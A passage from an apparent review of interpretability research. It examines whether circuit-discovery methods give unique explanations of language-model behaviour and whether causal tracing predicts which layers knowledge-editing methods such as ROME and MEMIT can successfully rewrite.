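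Perhaps the circuits use different edges to do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in their copying task, using one search method and varying only how common the copied tokens were. A core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. In the study of legal filings, by contrast, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

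The smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, little better than guessing between two names, so we wouldn't expect them to agree. But agreement stayed low (kappa below 0.05) even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

The study covers one small model and one task. The researcher chose how to turn circuits into statements, and a different set of statements could give more or less agreement. More than half of the combinations produced no usable result, and the failures were spread unevenly across metrics, so the percentages depend partly on which combinations worked. The results are better evidence that the settings can change the conclusion than of how often this would happen in a large commercial model.

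The researcher proposes a test for companies that want to file such evidence. A company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how often the most common statement appears. A regulator who tolerates 10% disagreement would require that statement to appear at least 90% of the time. The statement about early layers would fail because its share is 41.1%. The regulator would need to check that the company had not left out inconvenient settings, but would not have to decide which settings are correct.

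### What a benchmark can standardize

A shared benchmark takes some of these choices out of researchers' hands. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide standard tasks and models and a fixed set of corrupted partners for each prompt. They also keep one test set private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. Instead of choosing a cutoff, they test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, using

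faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated).

They then calculate two summaries because researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. The average faithfulness across sizes is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while the average distance from 1 is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A circuit that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely might have a faithfulness of 1.3, which improves the first summary but worsens the second.

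The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but its settings affect the ranking. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had an average distance of 0.03 when it used activations from the corrupted partner and 0.28 when it used mean activations. Random edges scored 0.75. The benchmark tests circuits with activations from the corrupted partner, so it favors methods that use the same activations to search for circuits.

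The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which let them check whether each method found the right edges. In this model, at least, the version of EAP-IG that did best overall on faithfulness was worse at finding the true circuit than ordinary edge attribution patching with mean activations. The two methods scored 0.71 and 0.78 respectively, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

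Mueller, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted prompt and the metric largely define the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, for example, the experiment tests how the model chooses Mary over a random name rather than over John. A benchmark can standardize the question, but researchers still have to decide which question to ask.

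## Can one behavior have several different and equally good explanations?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Similarly, an explanation of a model's behavior is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria, such as faithfulness. Researchers can find different circuits because of small samples or arbitrary settings, even when only one circuit is right. Identifiability is about whether they would still disagree if every measurement were exact.

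Two explanations can seem equally good because only one is right and we can't tell which, or because both are right. The SuSiE example with four variables includes both cases. Of x₁ and x₂, only x₁ has an effect, but no data can show this. However, x₁ and x₄ both have effects, so someone who names both is right. Similarly, if two circuits can each do a task, the model may use both, or it may use only one that the tests can't identify.

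### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained very small MLPs on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list all the candidate explanations and test each one against the field's usual criteria. The criteria failed to single out one explanation at any of four stages:

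- Several circuits reproduced the network's behavior without a single error.
- One circuit could have several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.
- Several algorithms were perfectly aligned with the same network, meaning that a change to a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as a change to the matching activations.
- One algorithm could align with several different subspaces of the network, which are sets of directions in its activations.

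In one network trained on XOR, they counted 85 error-free circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

A small invented example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose one neuron computes "A or B", a second computes "A and B", and a third combines them to produce the XOR of A and B. The third neuron must output 1 when only the first is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. The second neuron is never on alone, because the first is on whenever A and B are both 1. The third neuron could therefore be computing either "the first but not the second" or the XOR of the first and second, and no input to the network distinguishes the two. A researcher could use patching to turn on only the second neuron, but the result would describe a state that the network never enters by itself.

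Language models are much larger, and nobody can list all their possible circuits. Researchers can only search for alternatives, and the way they search affects what they find.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues, who reject the assumption that each function has a unique mechanism, searched for alternatives in GPT-2 small. They built on a method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which argues that circuits are rarely worth finding unless they can operate by themselves. The method therefore tests a circuit with everything outside it set to zero. (Its name for a circuit that passes is a "sheaf".)

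The search leaves the model's weights alone and puts an on-off switch, or mask, on each of its 32,491 edges. It then adjusts the probability that each switch is on, so as to minimize

loss = error on the task + *a* × size of the circuit + *b* × performance of the rest of the model + *c* × overlap with earlier circuits.

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term. The overlap is the sum of the probabilities for all edges in earlier circuits, divided by the number of edges in the model. This last term is new and penalizes reusing an edge, so the search avoids earlier circuits where possible.

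For the indirect-object task, the search found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each contains less than 4% of the model's edges, and each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that are in at least one of them. That is about twice the 46 or so edges that random circuits of the same sizes would share. In eight other sets of prompts, about grammar and Python code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

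Without the penalty, the results of two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% on the indirect-object task. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake an overlap of this size for evidence that their method has found the one true mechanism.

The two circuits differ mostly in how components are connected, and much less in which heads and MLP blocks they use. Circuit A includes 68% of the model's components and circuit B includes 73%. The two sets overlap by 64%, while random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. At the level of components, neither circuit localizes the task to a small part of the model.

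The circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. When the researchers removed all of A's edges, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were a separate mechanism that the model could use without A, the model should still have performed well. Either B depends on the few edges it shares with A, or edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

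### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges were in all of them. The researchers see this as evidence that the searches were not converging on a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges were more than 90% accurate by themselves, so the circuits seem to share a small core with many possible additions.

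From the 11 edges, they extracted a circuit with just three, which was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

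No single edge is necessary, but the model needs at least two of the three. Testing one edge at a time would miss this. When L10H7 no longer feeds the output directly, also removing the edge into it lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. This drop is hard to explain, because that edge can then affect the answer only through the MLP block in the same layer and the parts of the last layer.

When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%, but it did find accurate circuits when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. They conclude that the core seems indispensable only because the task combines two kinds of sentences. The search may also have succeeded on the separated sentences for another reason. In sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name,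 and with the other order it is always the second. A circuit could therefore do well on either kind alone by relying on position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Such a circuit would be solving an easier task, so it would not show that the original task can be solved in a different way.

### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

Choosing which parts of a network to keep can make it do things that it never learned. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) cites several studies in which networks with random, untrained weights performed well once researchers had found the right mask, or selection of parts to keep. *Break It Down* (2023) points out that if masks trained on a random network gave the same results as masks trained on the real one, the circuits would reveal little about what the real model had learned. The study therefore also trained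 masks on randomly initialized models as a control.

The same doubt applies to circuits A and B, because the intact model never runs with 96% of its edges set to zero. The three-edge circuit is a specific concern because it usually gets the name right even though its only head, L10H7, makes the right name less likely in the intact model.

The wiring suggests how this could happen. The three-edge circuit gives the head the information it moves, but not the inputs that determine where it attends. Without those inputs, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If it lowers the score of every name it reads, it would lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then give the right answer by a method that the intact model does not use. Researchers could test this by looking at the head's attention when the circuit runs alone.

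Chen and colleagues answer part of the objection by using methods that replace the activations along removed edges with activations from other prompts. One of these methods is ACDC, whose circuits depend on the order in which it visits the heads. Across different orders, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 (about half) were in every circuit. With zero ablation, which is harsher, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 (14%) were in every circuit.

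The other method, Edge Pruning, trains masks. When its circuits only had to choose the right name, they averaged 320 edges and had just 35 in common, so zero ablation cannot be the whole reason for the low overlap. The circuits were more alike when they had to account for more of the model's output by reproducing its probabilities for the entire vocabulary. They then averaged 498 edges and had 226 in common. Chen and colleagues think the additional shared edges mostly preserve other parts of the output and have little to do with the task.

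These comparisons make it less likely that the ablation method created the disagreement. But they all use trained models, so they do not directly test whether a search can build a working circuit from parts that the model uses for something else. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would be a better test.

### Can counting prove that alternatives exist?

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which assumes that the effects of a model's parts on its output add up when the model is close to its normal operation. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its parts' effects. A large model has a huge number of possible circuits, but their effects can differ noticeably in only a limited number of ways. If there are more circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. Under a stronger version of this condition,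 two such circuits must also share few parts. The small differences in effect do not change the model's answer if that answer scores far enough above the alternatives.

How much this proves depends on the number of prompts. The proof treats a circuit as a set of heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits contain exactly half of them. If each prompt gives one score with 100 distinguishable levels, 22 prompts allow 10⁴⁴ different results, so some circuits must match on all of them. With 23 prompts there are 10⁴⁶ possible results, and a match is no longer guaranteed. For circuits of 1,000 individual edges, the limit rises to about 970 prompts. Alternatives may still exist with more prompts, but this counting argument does not prove it.

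A bigger gap is that two circuits with the same effect may both be wrong. The counting argument shows that they match each other, but the proof only assumes that they also stay close to the full model, which is most of what faithfulness means. The theorem therefore explains how several good circuits could coexist, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

Researchers can exhaustively test a small enough group of components, even in a real language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all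 18 neurons or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

Yavuz used smaller models and measured the effect of every subset of neurons within groups of 12. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Yavuz scored the effect using the margin, which is the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen alternative.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. For eight of the original ten questions, the group contained separate subsets that each produced at least half the full effect.

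Replacing these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions did almost nothing, even though by the usual standards the group appears to store knowledge about capitals. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a value of about 2.5. The answer depended on this constant signal, and Yavuz found no sign that it contained information about a particular city. The separate subsets were therefore equally good ways to remove the constant signal, rather than competing explanations of where the model stores "Paris".

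The second study used new questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer, the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 10 or 11 of these questions correctly and confidently enough for the questions to be included. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

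| Model | Answers changed by the full group | Smallest subset that changed the answer | Questions with separate subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 (odds below about 55 to 1), but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is only suggestive.

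Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons change the answer, and two sets of five can have no neurons in common. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Whether the group looks unique depends on how close the model was to changing its answer, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases. The real effects were close to additive, though a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

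The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but not how the model produces it. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92% in a typical case, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz also used only the margin to identify the separate subsets, without checking what text the model would then write. The results are good evidence that such a group of neurons is not the only possible one, but they do not show that a model contains two complete mechanisms for answering the question.

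### A circuit without a backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) provide the clearest contrary evidence in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how models predict whether a cause is living or non-living. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Searches with three samples of prompts gave circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%.

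A few edges mattered far more than the rest. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while removing other sets of 20, taken from those ranked 21 to 200, never lowered it below 0.58. The researchers then deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best one had a faithfulness below 0.0005. Even when they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best replacement reached just 0.06.

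This is hard to reconcile with many complete, independent circuits for the same task, but easier to reconcile with several mechanisms that share an essential part. The connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in the animacy circuits, and many later computations may depend on it. Cutting it could therefore disable several mechanisms at once, so the resulting failure wouldn't show that there was only one.

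The results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. They found many circuits that differed in most of their edges, but none that worked on the full task without the three-edge core. The searches also had different aims. Punzo and colleagues tested whether a second circuit would work after the first was removed, while the overlap penalty only discourages shared edges, so the search can keep the few that the task requires.

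Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might be spread over many edges, or might appear only with a different search objective or different data. They do not present their circuits as the only possible descriptions. The circuits often failed when both the sentences and the expected answers changed, although the full models could still do the task. Other parts of the models must therefore contribute in those cases.

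### One dataset, several mechanisms

Several explanations of a behavior can also be true because a model handles different prompts in different ways. A single circuit averaged over the whole dataset would hide these differences.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks to demonstrate the problem. Half of their prompts were additions, such as "10 + 50 =". The others tested entity binding, or keeping track of which object is where. In one of these, a key is in one box and a rose is in another, and the model has to name the object in the first box. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the additions alone, the box prompts alone, and the mixture.

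| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's prompts, so the model apparently does the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on the mixed dataset did well on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know the dataset was mixed could easily mistake this faithful circuit for a single mechanism.

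The same thing may happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three names instead of two, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret because the circuit that works on both variants may contain everything the other variant needs and more.

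To address this, they calculate every edge's score for each prompt, group the prompts with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. This completely separated prompts from different tasks. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it also put at least 87% of the prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. But for the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Grouping can therefore reveal large differences in how a model handles its prompts, but it is not yet reliable for subtle ones.

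### Which circuits does the model use?

Different circuits may also be versions of a single mechanism. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, circuits with different edges shared a core that accounted for nearly all of the behavior. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the study of legal documentation in the previous section, found that whether one circuit succeeded on a prompt was almost unrelated to whether another did, which would be unexpected if the circuits were versions of one mechanism.

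When two circuits both pass a faithfulness test, researchers can learn more by removing edges from the intact model. The table shows the simplest results to expect for two circuits that share some edges. "Own edges" belong to only one circuit.

| What the model does | Remove A's own edges | Remove B's own edges | Remove both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A, while B works only in isolation | Fails | No change | Fails |
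| Uses only the edges they share | No change | No change | No change |
| Can use either one | No change | No change | Fails |
| Adds their contributions together | Partial loss | Partial loss | Larger loss |
| Uses A for some prompts and B for others | Fails on the first kind | Fails on the second kind | Fails on both |

In the first case, only one circuit explains the behavior, and the circuits tied because testing them in isolation could not reveal which one. In the last three cases, an account that names only one circuit is incomplete. Real results will often be less clear, because later layers may compensate for a removal and removing many edges can disrupt a model in other ways. Individual prompts also matter, because averaging across them could make the last case look like the one before it.

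The test that lowered GPT-2 small's accuracy to 46.2% removed both the 1,062 edges that belong only to circuit A and the 96 edges that A shares with circuit B, so it cannot show whether the model uses B. Removing only the 1,062 edges would be the decisive test.

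## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Successfully editing a fact in a layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Some studies have used editing to check a location, reasoning that rewriting the layer that stores a fact should change the fact, and that rewriting other layers should work less well. Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that used this kind of reasoning, including the one in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Their editing method works, but it also works in layers where tracing finds little.

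### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes a single matrix *W*, the second matrix in one MLP block, which turns the activations of the block's neurons into its output. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table. The input at the last token of the subject's name is a key, *k*, which identifies the subject. The output, *Wk*, is a value, which represents what the model knows about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher would:

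1. Run the model on the name and record the key *k* at its last token.
2. Find a new value, *v*\*, by adjusting the block's output at that token with gradient descent until the model completes the prompt with "Paris".
3. Add a matrix Δ to *W* so that the old key produces the new value, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Step 3 has an exact solution:

Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*) × *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

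Here *C* describes how keys vary across a large sample of ordinary text. Δ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. For any other key *k′*, the edit changes the output by

(*v*\* − *Wk*) × *s*, where *s* = *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k′* ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

The factor *s* is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for a subject with an unrelated key. If *s* were 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit would shift the Eiffel Tower's value 5% as much as it shifts the Space Needle's.

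The model processes text from left to right, so the key is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the Space Needle's city or its architect. The edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and the key does not limit the edit's effect to one question.

MEMIT, the follow-up method for editing many facts at once, spreads the change over several neighboring layers. With six layers, the lowest makes one sixth of the change, the next makes one fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer makes the rest. MEMIT also balances the new facts against the old ones rather than requiring an exact match to the new values. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that ROME's objective is the limiting case in which the new facts get all the weight.

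Their experiments also show that an edit's success depends on more than its location. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MEMIT failed after about 2,000 edits when they made the edits one after another. Batch editing, which optimizes all the edits together, still worked with 10,000.

The researchers used causal traces averaged over many facts to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9.

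### 652 facts in GPT-J

An average can hide large differences between facts, so Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false alternative, and chose only facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME edits at layer 6 should have been less successful for those facts.

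They measured the success of an edit with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.90. For each fact, the researchers edited nine layers separately and compared each score with the fact's tracing effect at that layer.

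At layer 6, rewrite scores averaged 99% and had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer tended to be slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect adds almost nothing to a prediction of the rewrite score once the edited layer is known.

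The result held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for different window sizes, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one might expect location to matter most. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 percentage points.

### Was there anything left to predict?

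ROME may have worked too well for this test. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, and when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for any measurement to predict.

The exception also explains why layer choice appears so important. ROME changes the vector at the subject's name, and an attention head must then carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. No attention head follows an edit in the last layer, so an edit there has almost no way to work. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report are consistent with an average score near 0 at layer 28, the last layer, and close to 1 at the others. Most of the 94.7% therefore comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, and it doesn't show that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer.

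Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which trains the chosen weights directly on the new answer but limits how much each one can change. These methods provide a better test because their results varied more among facts edited at the same layer.

| Editing method | Variance explained by layer | Variance explained by layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
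| Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7% | 67.8% |

With these methods, 22% to 32% of the variance was left for tracing to explain, and tracing explained at most about a hundredth of that. ROME's results on reworded prompts were also far from the ceiling, since layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 points. Some of the remaining variance is probably unpredictable noise, but the ceiling can't be the main reason for the negative result.

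### Four other kinds of edit

Another possible reason is that tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the prompt, while ROME makes the model give a false answer to an undamaged prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance that tracing provided for any of the four editing methods.

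| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the model give the true answer although the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

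Fact forcing has the same goal as tracing and uses the same noised input, and it is the only editing problem where tracing results are noticeably related to editing success. Even there, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about a noised subject.

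Tracing added almost nothing for either kind of edit, at most 0.3 points for erasing a fact and 0.2 points for inserting a false answer. The erasure result is more surprising because one might expect a fact's location to matter more for removing it than for adding a competing one.

Hase and colleagues' negative result is about which layer to edit, and it comes from tests on short English statements in two models with at most 6 billion parameters. They don't conclude that the traces are wrong. Tracing drew attention to the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better when it edits the vector at that token than at others.

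### Results in newer models

In newer models, tracing is still little help in deciding where to edit an individual fact, but it can help in choosing one layer, or a few, for editing all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared using the best layer for each fact with using the single layer that had the best average across all facts. Both strategies require knowing the results in advance. In most tests, the single layer did nearly as well and rewrote facts with over 95% accuracy. The best single layer varied between models but much less between datasets, so researchers could find a good one by trying edits on a tenth of the facts.

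Tracing often failed to find that layer. The gap was widest on WikiBio, the hardest dataset for two of the three models:

| Choice of layer on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Datta and colleagues propose a faster way to choose which layer to edit. For each layer, they calculate the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the old answer more likely, and the direction that would make the new answer more likely. They choose the layer where these two directions agree most. In GPT-2 XL, this improved an overall score by an average of about 2% compared with tracing. Tracing still beat a random choice of layer, so it has some value as a guide to the model as a whole.

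*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows how much the match between tracing results and editing success can vary between models. The researchers ranked groups of layers in two models that fill in masked words, first by average tracing effect and then by how well edits there worked. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

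Faulty tracing doesn't seem to explain the low correlation in Dream. Results from two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on setting MLP outputs to zero, each had a correlation of 0.98 with the tracing results in that model. Three methods can agree on where the model recalls facts and still be a poor guide to where edits succeed. The researchers chose which layers to edit by trying edits at different layers.

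The traced location can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the trace for the Eiffel Tower and "Paris" peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences was the prompt. For a fact about the Space Needle, the peak moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and changing the sentence may also change what the model has to retrieve. But an edit is supposed to work for every wording, so a location that depends on the wording can't identify a single layer to edit.

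Tracing nevertheless remains common. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six neighboring layers in each of six models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers selected by tracing with the last three layers of a version of Gemma 3. Edits to the traced layers produced the intended answer 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the last three. The traced layers had a larger advantage on one of the more detailed tests of generalization (75.0 against 70.9) but did slightly worse on a detailed test of side effects.

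### Random heads and truthful answers

The evidence so far concerns facts and MLP layers. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads and a broader behavior, giving truthful answers. They started from an earlier method that seemed to locate truthfulness in a few heads of Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a probe to tell from the head's activations whether an answer was true, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

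As the model generates text, the earlier method then adds a fixed vector at each of these heads, pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. Wang and Veitch tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They multiplied scores for truthfulness and informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer.

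With this simple edit, the 16 selected heads did much better than random sets of 16. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. Comparing against random sets is a stronger control than many localization studies include, and the result seems to confirm that the selected heads are special.

But the probe and the edit used the same information. If a head's activations don't separate true answers from false ones, its probe will be inaccurate, and the vector between the two groups' averages will be mostly noise. Editing the random heads might have failed because the method chose bad edits for them, and better edits to the same heads might have worked.

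Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find a good edit for each set of heads. The training made true answers more likely relative to false ones, while the edit could change only the outputs of the chosen heads. The optimized edit to the 16 selected heads did about as well as one that could use all the heads. Optimized edits to random sets of 16 often did just as well.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so the researchers also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit that used all the heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample was typical, about 200 heads in the model would work equally well, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

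Location still made some difference. The other 19 heads did not match the full edit, and the heads selected by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest these heads may be more closely connected with what the model "knows" than with what it says, but they don't consider the evidence strong.

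### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, since all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose six layers each raise the score of "Seattle" by 1 point relative to "Paris". An edit that makes any layer add 10 points for "Paris" will change the answer, even if that layer originally added nothing. The edit only has to come before the attention heads that carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

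They consider this somewhat surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that information has to arrive at the right stage. ROME may avoid this problem because it computes a separate vector for whichever layer it edits. It finds that vector by gradient descent through all the later layers, so the vector suits how those layers use it.

A trained edit can also create a behavior that was not there before. A random head in Alpaca-7B may have had no role in truthfulness until Wang and Veitch trained a vector for it. In that case, the edit shows what the rest of the model will respond to but provides no evidence about what the head did before.

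A different explanation is that tracing looks for the wrong thing. It measures activations, which show where information passes, while an edit like ROME changes weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tested how far the two kinds of location differ. They used pairs of models with the same architecture, one before and one after training to follow instructions. For each component, they copied the weights from the trained model into the untrained one and kept the prompt the same. They then measured

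weight-patching effect = (score with the copied weights − untrained model's score) ÷ (trained model's score − untrained model's score).

The score measures how similar the model's internal state is to a direction associated with following the instruction. An effect of 1 would mean that this component's weights restored the whole difference. For comparison, the researchers also copied activations instead of weights.

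In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to answer in capital letters, copying activations selected mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights selected neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring them in the untrained model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably produce the signal, while the heads collect it and pass it on.

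The two results are connected. The researchers traced backwards from each of the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supplied it. On average, about half of those neurons were among the ones that weight patching had selected. Over six kinds of instruction, the average was 35%. Activation patching can therefore be a useful first step toward finding the weights, even when it doesn't identify them directly.

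These experiments were about instructions, and facts might be stored differently. Weight patching also requires a second model that lacks the behavior, and it can only find weights that differ between the two. It would miss unchanged weights that already supported the behavior before the extra training.

If the problem is that tracing finds the wrong weights, a method that found the right ones should predict which edits succeed. If edits instead override whatever the model has stored, even knowing exactly where a fact is stored would be of little help. The second explanation fits ROME's high scores at eight of the nine tested layers more easily, since it is unlikely that nearly every fact is stored in all eight.

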